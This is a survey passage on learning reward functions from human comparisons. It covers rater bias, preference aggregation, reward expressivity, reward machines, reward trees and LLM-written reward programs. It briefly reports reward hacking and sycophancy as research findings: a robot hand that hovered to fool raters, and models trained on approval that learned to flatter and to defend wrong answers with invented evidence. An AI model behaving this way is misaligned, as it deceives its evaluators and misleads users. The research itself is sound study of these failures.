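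The researchers then used the choices to train policies. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced a nearly perfect policy more often than the total-reward model did. With about 180 or more, both models always produced one. These results include a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected solely to improve the total-reward model's results. Without that batch, the total-reward model did worse than an agent that moved at random.

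The experiment was a fairly easy test for regret, because the subjects knew the exact payoffs and could see the whole map. Someone who doesn't know the best action can't judge how far an agent fell short of it. Regret also takes a lot of computation, since fitting requires finding the best policy for every reward function considered, and Knox and colleagues had to use an approximation. For a chatbot, the distinction may not always matter. The two models make the same predictions when both clips have the same start, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, which roughly describes two complete answers to a single question. It is less clear what people are judging when they compare two replies in the middle of a long conversation.

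### When people want different things

Training usually combines comparisons from many people into one reward. Suppose option A leaves 60 percent of people 1 point better off than option B would, and 40 percent 10 points worse off. If everyone chooses what is better for them, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, but its average effect relative to B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 points.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a chatbot to advise school students on university admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and mildly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, so the few students who depend on it don't hear about it.

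The reward model can't account for this because its input includes only the question and the answers, not the student's income. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this kind of missing information hidden context. It might also be the rater's identity, the instructions they were following or the day of the week.

More comparisons won't fix the problem, because the 40 percent would make the same choices if they lost only 0.1 points instead of 10, even though the average effect of A would then be +0.56. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by their average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

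Training instead ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by the average share of comparisons each wins against the others. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until each option's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so an option that wins more gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give every option its own score.

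The result can depend on which options are in the data. Suppose A and B are answers to a question, and someone adds C, a copy of B with a spelling mistake. Everyone prefers B to C, and opinions about A don't change.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A was ahead when there were only two answers, but B is ahead now, although nobody has changed their mind about either. B happens to have the better average effect, but it leads only because of a spelling mistake. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a serious problem for language models, which naturally produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to answers with many near-copies, but somebody then has to decide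 how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies. Small decisions about the data can also change which answer leads. If an engineer replaces each split vote with the majority's choice before training, as is common practice, A wins both its comparisons and takes the lead again.

Raters can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 percent who like A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls from 70 to 40 percent, C's rises to 50, and A wins.

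The Borda count can be a reasonable rule because it tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. Critics object that this rewards bland answers.

Even the guarantee of a Borda count can fail when the reward model has a limited form, such as a weighted sum of fixed features. One set of weights then has to fit all the comparisons, and the model may get some of them wrong. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers. A reward program that adds up weighted tests has this form, so fitting its weights to comparisons carries the same risk.

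### How much is lost, and what might help

In the example with A and B, we assumed that people never choose against their own interests. Mistakes would help here too. If everyone followed the Bradley–Terry model, the 60 percent with a little to gain would choose A only 73 percent of the time, while the people with 10 points to lose would almost never choose it. A would then win just 44 percent of comparisons, so B, the right option, would come out ahead. But how much people care soon stops making much difference, because someone with 100 points to lose avoids A hardly more often than someone with 10.

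*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much this can reduce average benefit in the worst case. It puts each person's benefit on a scale from 0 to 1 and uses β to describe how reliably people choose the better option. If each person makes only one comparison, every possible method falls short of the best policy by a factor of at least about β/2 for some population. With β = 10, for example, the method may deliver only a fifth of the best policy's benefit. Standard training from comparisons can fall short by at least about twice that factor, and by far more when the policy must also stay close to its starting point. These are worst cases constructed mathematically, and they give little indication of the loss in a typical population.

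An alternative called Nash learning has the lowest possible worst-case loss, about β/2. It looks for a policy whose answers people would choose at least half the time against those of any rival policy, without scoring the answers. Nash learning can also handle cycles, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. No single list of scores can represent such a cycle, but a policy can vary its answers.

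Richer data from each person can recover some of the information that single comparisons miss. If half of all answers favour A, everyone may be indifferent, or two groups may have strong but opposite preferences. Asking each person twice distinguishes these cases, because indifferent people often contradict themselves and people with strong preferences don't. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can reveal which types of people a population contains, if their preferences have a fairly simple structure. Response times may also show how strongly people feel.

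Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data affects people's choices. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some raters were instructed to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's data didn't include which instruction each rater had followed. The predicted ranges were much wider when the researchers mixed the two sets of comparisons than when they used either alone.

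They then tried the reward models on jailbreaks, requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25.1 percent of cases. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom of its range, this fell to 13.4 percent. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer on ordinary requests fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. They didn't train a chatbot with these scores, so the benefit for a finished system is unproven.

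A more ambitious approach is to learn a separate reward for each person. Doing this from scratch would take too many comparisons, so several recent methods assume that everyone's reward is a different mixture of a few shared scores. For example, one person may care mostly about accuracy and another about brevity. A new user then has to answer only enough questions to determine their mixture. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists several such methods, including PReF (2025), which selects questions that help it learn a user's mixture quickly. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that the shared scores can be worked out only because users differ. If everybody wanted accuracy and brevity in the same proportions, it would be impossible to tell from the data that they were separate scores.

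Personalised methods often require information about which answers came from the same person, and datasets don't always record this. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that even finding the single policy with the best average result may require this information. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) tries to do without it by learning the shared directions of taste from anonymous comparisons.

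Separate rewards would solve the Pell Grant problem, because each student could get different advice. They can't help when everyone shares the same outcome, such as a delivery robot's route through a shared corridor. Tailoring a chatbot to its user can also make it too agreeable. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 language models a profile of the user just before a question. The profile made the models about 7 percentage points more likely to agree when they should have objected. The study put the profiles in the prompt and didn't use a personalised reward, but a reward fitted to one person's choices could easily have the same effect.

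### When people misjudge what they see

In OpenAI's early work with human feedback, people compared video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The raters knew what they wanted and agreed about it, but the camera angle misled them. The researchers then added lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

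More raters wouldn't have helped, because they were all looking from the same angle. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as the data grows, but mistakes that raters share don't, and researchers can't find those by checking whether raters agree.

When people compare texts, the best-known errors they share are preferring longer answers and preferring answers that agree with them. The direct effect of length can be small. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, the chosen answers averaged only about three words longer than the rejected ones. Persuasive writing is probably a bigger problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models trained on human approval learned to defend wrong answers with invented or one-sided evidence. People's approval rose, but the answers were hardly more correct.

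Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the most detailed account of agreement. Earlier studies had found that people prefer answers that match their own views, and many researchers concluded that human feedback teaches chatbots to flatter. Because agreeing with someone who is right isn't flattery, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. In tests, the model's judgments matched people's labels about 92 percent of the time.

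| Dataset | Who compared the answers | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining they were the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

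In the remaining comparisons, both answers were equally agreeable. For HH-RLHF, the gap was much larger when the user had made a valid factual claim (+14.5) than when they had made an invalid moral one, so these raters mostly rewarded deserved agreement. Chatbot Arena is more worrying because its voters, who were judging answers to their own questions, strongly preferred support for invalid claims about morals or relationships. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these differences depend partly on how each project asked for judgements. If so, better instructions and a better choice of raters could remove some of the bias.

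A slight bias in raters' choices can have a large effect after training. Suppose a truthful answer and a flattering one start out equally likely, and raters choose the flattering one 55 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the flattering answer's reward is then 0.2 points higher. With the penalty strength of 0.05 used earlier, the best policy would in theory give the flattering answer 98 percent of the time. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that light training increases agreement with false claims whenever the reward is higher on average for agreeing than for correcting, and they trace this gap to bias in the raters' choices.

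Replacing people with a language model may make comparisons favour flattery more. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that people favoured flattering answers about 50 percent of the time, while language models acting as judges favoured them about 75 to 85 percent of the time. This matters for rubrics because they usually depend on such judges.

A comparison shows which answer someone preferred but not why, so a neural reward model can learn to reward flattery without anyone noticing. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) argues that building the reward from written criteria gives some protection. If flattery is one of the criteria, engineers can see how much it adds to the score and turn it into a penalty. If none of the criteria reflects flattery, the reward is less able to learn it, but it is also less able to learn good qualities that nobody listed.

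### Preferences, interests and values

Even if raters never made mistakes about what they saw, some critics would object that what people prefer isn't the same as what is good for them or what they believe is right. Someone may prefer the answer that praises their business plan and then lose their savings. Someone else may choose to watch another video every evening while wishing they didn't.

*Position* (2026) argues that AI systems should follow people's aspirations instead of their flaws. It proposes a minimum standard that no preference can override, and acknowledges that this would rule out many preferences people actually have. It also discusses a 2025 paper by Zhi-Xuan and others, who reject the idea that matching people's preferences makes an AI system aligned. They want the people a system affects to negotiate standards for its behavior.

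Defenders of reward learning can reply that preferences only need to be evidence of a person's interests and values, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is still useful to anyone who knows about the error. Similarly, a person who picks the flattering review of their business plan probably wants the business to succeed, and a good adviser would give that goal more weight than the choice of review.

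This reply is reasonable, but it depends on knowing how people's choices go wrong, and comparisons alone can't provide that. A person who wants the truth but falls for flattery makes the same choices as a person who enjoys flattery. More comparisons of the same kind won't separate these two people, just as they won't separate the penalty of 1 point per step from the reward of 1 point per step.

Other evidence can sometimes show whether a choice was a mistake. The raters could watch the robot hand from a second angle, and the business owner could compare the two reviews again a year later. If they change their minds once they know more, their first choice was probably a mistake. But better information can't settle the Pell Grant case, because both groups of students judged their own interests correctly. Somebody still has to decide how much a large benefit to a few people should count against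 a small inconvenience to many.

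## Which goals each form of reward can express

Even someone who knew exactly what a person wanted would have to express that goal as a reward function, and not every form of reward function can express every goal.

Researchers can mean three things when they call one form of reward more expressive than another. For example, Gareth Wild planned to park in every space at a grocery store. A less expressive form might have no reward function that matches this goal, might have only a very large one, or might have a short one that a computer would struggle to find from Wild's choices between pairs of parking days.

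In principle, a program can express whatever a neural network can, because a neural network is itself a program. Anyone could write out its weights and arithmetic as code that returns the same scores, but nobody could read that code. The limits that apply in principle come from how much of the agent's behaviour the reward function takes into account.

### Rewards that depend on one moment

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's current state, the action it takes and the state it reaches. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such a reward can express, and found very small tasks that it can't.

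The paper's main example has two states and two actions. The states can be pictured as a left room and a right room, and the actions as pressing a red or a blue button. The agent alternates between the rooms whichever button it presses. Its task is to press different colours in the two rooms.

A Markov reward assigns a fixed number to each colour in each room. These numbers are L(red) and L(blue) in the left room, and R(red) and R(blue) in the right room.

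| Left room | Right room | Acceptable? | Reward for one visit to each room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | L(red) + R(blue) |
| Blue | Red | Yes | L(blue) + R(red) |
| Red | Red | No | L(red) + R(red) |
| Blue | Blue | No | L(blue) + R(blue) |

The rewards of the two acceptable policies add up to L(red) + L(blue) + R(red) + R(blue), and so do the rewards of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more reward than the unacceptable ones. If a designer makes both acceptable policies optimal, all four policies tie.

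This happens because the agent can combine actions from different optimal policies. If one optimal policy presses red on the left, red remains a best choice there whatever the agent does on the right. The agent can therefore also press red on the right, as the other optimal policy does. Abel and colleagues add that changing how the agent moves between the states or how much later rewards count doesn't prevent this.

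A designer who needs only one acceptable policy can avoid the problem by giving a point for pressing red on the left and a point for pressing blue on the right. But this reward specifies only that policy, not what makes it acceptable. If the red button on the left breaks, the agent has to press blue there. It still earns a point for blue on the right, so it presses blue in both rooms and fails the task.

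Whether a Markov reward can express a goal also depends on whether all the allowed policies must score equally. Suppose the only forbidden policy is pressing blue in both rooms. No Markov reward gives the other three policies exactly the same score and the forbidden one a lower score. But a reward of one point for every red press gives those three 2, 1 and 1 points and the forbidden policy 0, which may be good enough.

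In a more natural example from the same study, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another example is less troubling because it requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains, two policies that differ only in such a state earn the same reward under any reward function.

To test how often a set of acceptable policies has no matching Markov reward, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets for each of many small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The experiment gives little evidence about how often this happens with people's actual goals, because the sets were chosen at random.

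The study also shows that a computer can quickly find a suitable Markov reward, or prove that none exists, when given a list of acceptable policies and a full description of a small environment. The description is essential because the same task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both.

### What memory adds

The two-room task becomes easy if the reward function can use the agent's previous press. The function gives 1 point whenever the agent presses a different colour from the last one. Both acceptable policies then earn a point for every press after the first, and the other two earn nothing.

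A reward machine stores this kind of memory in a readable form. It has a fixed number of states that record what has happened so far, and rules for moving between them. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on decorations. The machine has three states: no coffee, carrying coffee and finished.

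| Machine's state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Agent reaches the coffee | Carrying coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Agent steps on a decoration | Finished | 0 |
| Carrying coffee | Agent reaches the office | Finished | 1 |
| Carrying coffee | Agent steps on a decoration | Finished | 0 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and earns nothing. Suppose the agent walks into the office, goes back for the coffee and then walks into the office again. The two arrivals may look identical, but the first earns 0 and the second earns 1.

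The agent also needs the machine's state as input to choose between heading for the coffee and heading for the office. Training therefore treats each combination of position and machine state as a separate situation. With 100 grid positions and two machine states before the task ends, the agent has to learn what to do in 200 situations. The reward is a Markov reward again over these combinations, so standard training methods still work.

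Giving the learning algorithm access to the machine can also speed up training. The algorithm can calculate the reward each step would have earned in every state of the machine, so a walk to the office without coffee also helps the agent learn to make the trip with coffee.

Both programs and neural networks can give rewards that depend on the past. A program can do so by scoring whole trajectories, and the interpreter for the bedroom games draws on the idea of reward machines. A neural network can do so if it takes in the whole trajectory, as a chatbot's reward model does when it scores an answer. The networks of Christiano and colleagues scored each moment separately and added up the results, so they had the same limit as any Markov reward, except where the input included some of the past. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms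 in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many methods for learning rewards share this limit.

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective and worked out, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can express everything the second can. They argue that none is both highly expressive and easy to optimise. They also prove that a method that calculates an ordinary return and then applies a second function to it can match any score for whole trajectories, which shows how little it can mean to express a goal "in principle".

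As a simplified example, suppose there are nine kinds of step, with rewards of 1 to 9 points, and each step's reward counts a tenth as much as the previous step's. If the return is 3.172, the agent took step 3, then step 1, then step 7, then step 2. The second function can recover the entire history from this number and give that history any score the designer likes. But a difference in the tenth decimal place could change the score completely, so training an agent this way seems unlikely to work.

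### How large the description has to be

A reward machine with a fixed number of states can count only up to a limit. It can reward every third delivery by cycling through three states, but Toro Icarte and colleagues note that it can't represent a reward that depends on how many times the agent has visited a place if that number has no upper bound.

A reward machine can express the goal of parking in every space in a car park, because the number of spaces is finite. But it needs a separate state for each combination of spaces the driver has already used, and a car park with 20 spaces has 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. An ordinary program can do the same job in a few lines, by adding each new space to a list and returning the length of the list.

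Researchers have since looked for machines with more memory. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, takes its name from pushdown automata, which are finite-state machines with an added stack, a form of memory that can grow as needed.

Neural networks are better than programs at expressing goals that depend on how something looks or reads. A program that judged scrambled eggs from camera pixels would need definitions of wetness, texture and burning, and nobody knows how to write short ones. A network may need millions of weights for the same task, but nobody has to write them by hand.

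### Exact counts and absolute prohibitions

A network that takes in the whole trajectory could learn to count balls in a bin, but nothing in its training forces the count to be exact. If the training clips never show more than ten balls, a network that gives eleven balls the same score as ten fits the data as well as one that counts correctly. A program that adds 1 for each ball treats the eleventh the same way as the first. This doesn't show how often networks miscount in practice, but the best scalar model's trouble with rules like "without the letter u" suggests that the worry is justified.

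Prohibitions raise a similar problem. Suppose a network scores each moment separately and gives −8 for breaking a vase and 1 for each delivery. Nine deliveries then outweigh a broken vase, and a larger penalty only raises the number needed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a clip that people would never choose needs a score infinitely far below the others, but a network's scores are finite. A program can return zero for any trajectory with a broken vase, however many deliveries it contains.

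Even when a rule is exact, the agent may not treat the prohibition as absolute. Suppose the coffee agent can take a safe route of 40 steps, or a route of 20 steps with a 10 percent chance of breaking a decoration. Each step of delay reduces the value of the reward by 1 percent. The safe route is worth 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67 points, and the risky one is worth 0.9 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.74 points on average. The agent therefore takes the risky route, even though the reward machine correctly detects every broken decoration.

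Linear temporal logic handles this case better. A formula in this logic is either true or false of a whole trajectory, and it can combine ordinary tests with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The coffee task becomes "always avoid the decorations, and eventually get the coffee and then reach the office". In the version that Subramani and colleagues analyse, a policy's value is the probability that the formula is true, so the safe route scores 1 and the risky one 0.9.

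But the formula is true whether a delivery takes 40 steps or 4,000, so the agent has no incentive to hurry. A designer could add a deadline, but every delivery before it would still count as equally good. This fits Subramani and colleagues' finding that reward machines and temporal logic can each express tasks that the other can't.

### Where the predicates come from

The reward machine for the coffee task has exact rules, but they apply only after something has detected that the agent has reached the coffee or broken a decoration. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a labelling function for this, which lists the predicates that are true at each step. This is trivial on their grid because every event corresponds to a marked square.

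In a real office, a camera system would have to recognise a cup of coffee and a broken vase. If it missed one broken vase in 20, the program would fail to penalise that one, however strict its rule. Reading the program wouldn't reveal the error, because it would be in the predicate. A network trained on comparisons faces the same visual problem, but nobody has to choose its predicates first.

Rubrics get round the lack of exact tests by having a language model judge each criterion, which makes the criteria softer than ordinary predicates. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, instead use a language model to write the predicates as code. Their system works with simulated physics puzzles and billiards:

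1. A person or a language model supplies short labels, such as "ball rolls over obstacle".
2. A language model writes a program to detect each event in the simulator's record, then produces many altered versions of it.
3. The computer scores each version. It prefers detectors that respond similarly to similar recordings and add something new to the collection, and it penalises long or slow code.
4. Detectors with a high enough score join the collection.
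5. When a user describes a goal in English, the system writes a reward program with the help of these detectors, and an optimiser searches for actions that score well.

People can inspect the resulting code, which is an advantage over a judge that only gives a verdict. But the score in step 3 doesn't test whether a detector labelled "bounce" responds to bounces, so a detector that consistently picked out some other event would also score well. The link between a detector and its label comes mainly from the language model that wrote the code, although a later step adjusts the detectors' weights using written summaries of 20 recordings. The full system also takes a weighted vote among several detectors for each label, so a person who wants to know what "bounce" means has to read several programs.

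Memery and Subr's detectors take simulator data as input, not camera images, and the system has to learn a new collection of detectors for each kind of environment. So language models can now supply some missing predicates, but mainly where a simulator already provides the objects' positions. That would have helped with the bedroom games, where "moving and not held" had to stand in for "thrown", but it doesn't yet help with the eggs.

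### Learning the order of events from people's choices

If the predicates are available, a computer can try to learn the rest of the rule from comparisons. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate this with a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its battery is limited and rain or a passing bird can hold it up, so it may not get to all of them. Its supervisor sorts the possible outcomes into four groups:

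- Best of all is to pollinate tulips first and then at least one other type.
- Another outcome is two types of flower, starting with daisies or orchids.
- Another is tulips only.
- The worst is to pollinate nothing, or only daisies, or only orchids.

The supervisor can't rank the two middle groups against each other, which is different from finding them equally good. If she found them equally good, adding a small bonus to the second group would make her choose it, but if she can't compare them, she might still be unable to decide. A single score can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The usual methods for learning rewards from comparisons produce a single score, whether as a network or a program, so they force a ranking on the supervisor.

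Rahmani and Fu's method stores the goal as a machine like the one for coffee, except that each state belongs to one of the four groups instead of giving points. The supervisor compares pairs of event sequences and says whether one is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared. The computer works out a partial ranking from these answers. It then builds a tree with a separate branch for every sequence it has seen, and merges parts of the tree to get a smaller machine that fits the answers.

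With a sufficiently informative set of answers, the method provably finds the smallest machine that represents the supervisor's preferences. Rahmani and Fu prove that for an arbitrary set, deciding whether a machine of a given size fits the answers is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Preferences like the bee's may therefore be hard to learn even though they are easy to write down. The method also assumes that every answer is correct, while the Bradley–Terry model allows for mistakes. And somebody has to specify at the start that the relevant events are pollinating tulips, daisies and orchids. If the supervisor cared about which flowers were wilting, no machine built from those three events could represent that preference.

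Other researchers are working on similar methods for continuous measurements such as speed and distance. Signal temporal logic can express the margin by which a trajectory meets a condition. For example, a car travelling at 45 km/h meets a 50 km/h limit by 5 km/h. Weighted versions also give some conditions more importance than others. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) applies this approach to robotics and Formula 1 racing, and *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (2026) examines what such formulas can express when used to rank examples.

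*RLAF* (2025) trains a reward function from a hand-specified automaton, which compares pairs of trajectories in place of a person. This removes the need for human labelling, but only for goals that somebody can already write as an automaton. The learned reward also only approximates the automaton's exact rule.

### Goals that resist formal statement

Some goals can't be expressed as a score for a single trajectory, whether a program or a neural network calculates the score. Suppose a clinic wants a robot to send each patient to one of two doctors at random with equal probability, and each trajectory covers one patient. If the reward is higher for one doctor, the best policy is to send every patient to that doctor. If the reward is the same for both, all policies are equally good under it, including one that always picks the same doctor. The goal is about the robot's probabilities of choosing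 each doctor, which a single trajectory doesn't show. Regularised reinforcement learning can address this by adding a term to the objective that depends directly on those probabilities.

Other goals are too vague to write as programs. Davidson and colleagues, who advocate using programs, give "I want to do well in school" as a goal they couldn't translate. They also warn that listeners may understand the same words differently, which would break their assumption that each goal described in ordinary language corresponds to one program. They don't expect their translations of the bedroom games to have preserved everything the participants meant.

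They suggest representing such a goal as a distribution over programs, or as a program with random elements. The rug-and-bin game shows how a distribution might work. The strict version of the rule returned 10 points for the same three throws that earned 15 under the looser version. If 60 percent of listeners would understand "from the rug" in the looser way, the average score is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13. The gap between the two scores also shows which throw is in dispute, so the computer could ask the game's inventor about it.

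A distribution over programs helps only if at least one of them is roughly right. For "do well in school", one program might count grades and another books read, but the person could mean something neither measures. If two people mean different things, the average is a compromise that may suit neither.

Supporters of neural networks can reply that a student could compare two school years without defining success. These comparisons would produce a score, but the student's choices would implicitly define "well," and that definition wouldn't be visible in the network.

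## How accurately each form is learned, and from how much human feedback

Finding the right reward function may take more comparisons than people are willing to give. Neural reward models have needed from hundreds to tens of thousands. Advocates of writing goals as programs hope to need far fewer. There are fewer short programs than settings of a network's weights, so each comparison should rule out a larger share of the candidates.

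A controlled test of this hope would change only the form of the reward, so that the program and the network learn from the same comparisons, measurements of behaviour and prior knowledge. One line of research comes close to this. The better-known successes of reward programs change several things at once, and most of the reduction in human feedback seems to come from something other than the form.

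### Fitting a tree to comparisons

A reward tree is a small program of nested yes-or-no questions about measurements. For example, the first question might be whether an aircraft is below an altitude of 50. If it is, the reward is low. If not, the next question is whether it is more than 73 away from its target. Each chain of answers ends at a "leaf", which holds a single reward. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced the method and tried it on four standard problems, with both people and synthetic labellers. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) then improved the method and compared it with neural networks.

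Small adjustments work for a network's weights but not for a tree. A tiny change to a threshold usually has no effect at all, and occasionally it moves a moment of behaviour into a different leaf. The improved method has four stages instead:

1. Score whole trajectories. The computer finds the set of scores, one per trajectory, that best explains the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Turn these into rewards for single moments. The computer divides each trajectory's score equally among its moments, and a leaf's reward is the average over all the moments that fall into it.
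3. Grow the tree. Starting from a single leaf, the computer tries every possible question at every leaf. It adds the one that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong, and repeats this until no single question helps.
4. Prune the tree. The computer removes questions one by one and keeps the version with the best balance of accuracy and size.

The second stage is the crudest. Suppose two flights of 20 moments each have scores of −10 and −40, so every moment counts as −0.5 in the first and −2 in the second. The first flight spends 2 moments below the altitude limit and the second spends 8. The leaf for low flying then gets (2 × −0.5 + 8 × −2) / 10 = −1.7, and the leaf for everything else gets (18 × −0.5 + 12 × −2) / 30 = −1.1. Low flying correctly gets the lower score, but the bad flight's 12 safe moments have also lowered the score of the other leaf. Over hundreds of flights,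 errors like this should mostly average out, and Bewley and Lecue found the simple rule more robust than several cleverer ones.

The tree is trained in the same kind of loop as a neural reward model. After each new flight, the computer grows a tree from scratch using all the comparisons so far, because extending the old tree locked in poor early choices.

### Trees against networks on three flying tasks

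The researchers tested the method in a simulator with three tasks for a fast jet. In Follow, the jet must turn round and fly in formation with another jet travelling in a straight line. In Chase, it must stay near a jet that turns at random, without dropping below a safe altitude. In Land, it must approach a runway. Each run used 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights, which a synthetic labeller answered without error using a hidden reward function.

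The tree and the network were given the same 30 measurements, such as distance, roll angle and engine thrust. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) explain in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* that they chose these in consultation with aerospace engineers, and that each hidden reward used some of the 30. The models therefore only had to learn from the comparisons which measurements mattered and how. This helps a tree a lot, because its rules can only use the measurements it is given.

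The results below are regret ratios, where 0 means that an agent trained on the learned reward did as well as one that had the hidden reward, and 1 means that it did no better than an agent acting at random. This measure is unrelated to Knox and colleagues' model of how people choose. The older trees used questions that grouped moments from flights with similar scores, rather than questions chosen by counting wrong predictions.

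| Task | Network, median of 10 runs | Tree, median | Older tree, median | Network, best run | Tree, best run | Older tree, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 | −0.010 | 0.057 | 0.158 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 | −0.051 | −0.011 | 0.065 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 | −0.030 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

A negative ratio means the agent did better with the learned reward than with the hidden one, as some of Christiano and colleagues' robots did.

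The network has the better median on every task, but a tree of about 20 leaves comes close on two of them. The gap is widest on Follow, which has the simplest hidden reward, a weighted sum of distance, closing speed and the difference in tilt between the two jets. Trees are bad at representing rewards that change steadily, because every distance within a leaf earns the same reward and the agent gains nothing by moving closer until it crosses a threshold. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks as the true reward gets more complicated, though they say more experiments are needed to test this.

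On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the labeller's choices more accurately than the networks did but produced worse agents. The same pattern appeared with RewardBench 2.

Results for both trees and networks didn't drop much with a quarter of the comparisons, or with a labeller that gave the wrong answer up to about 20 percent of the time. The trees' disadvantage tended to shrink as the data got scarcer or less reliable, but the networks stayed ahead in most cases. At best, the trees needed about as many comparisons as the networks, so these experiments don't show that a short, readable program can be learned from far fewer.

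The 2023 paper reports the same experiments and numbers, so it doesn't count as a second confirmation. Neither paper used comparisons from real pilots, and both leave this to future work.

### What one tree revealed

The researchers looked closely at their best tree for Chase, which had 17 leaves. The hidden reward for this task was

−( |distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50 )

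The tree split on all four of these quantities. One split matched the altitude limit of 50, and the leaf for flying below it had a suitably low reward. Agents trained on the tree flew below the limit in only 8 of 500 flights.

The tree did not capture the ideal distance of 20. Its lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so it gave the same reward at 40 as at 20, other things being equal. Bewley and colleagues suspect that too few of the comparisons depended on this difference. The tree also used a few measurements that the hidden reward ignored, such as closing speed. These flaws don't seem to have hurt the agent, since this is the tree with the ratio of −0.011.

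An engineer can also trace each reward back to the comparisons behind it. The low-altitude leaf held 30 moments from four flights. In 49 comparisons between a flight that had visited this leaf and one that had visited the leaf next to it, the labeller always preferred the second flight.

Another leaf gave a surprisingly high reward for being more than 73 away from the other jet. It contained only one moment, which came from the eighth best of the 200 flights and had received an equal share of that flight's good score.

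However, the researchers could tell that 43.3 was wrong because they had written the correct value, 20, themselves. An expert who had never put a number on the ideal distance would have to notice the problem from the tree alone, and whether people can do that is a separate question.

### Letting a language model write the reward

A tree starts with no prior knowledge of flying, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of code and text about robots and can often write a sensible reward program from a one-line description of the task. Eureka (2023), an influential early system of this kind, has a language model write several reward programs, trains an agent on each, and has the model improve on the best one. It needs a true score for the task to identify the best program. *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Text2Reward, another early system, uses human feedback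 to refine the code.

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ICPL*, kept most of Eureka's loop but replaced the true score with choices between videos. ICPL stands for In-Context Preference Learning, and works like this:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and some of the simulator's code, then writes six reward programs.
2. The computer trains an agent on each program and makes a video of the result.
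3. A person picks the best and the worst video.
4. GPT-4 gets the programs behind these two videos, along with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. It then writes six new programs.
5. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners.

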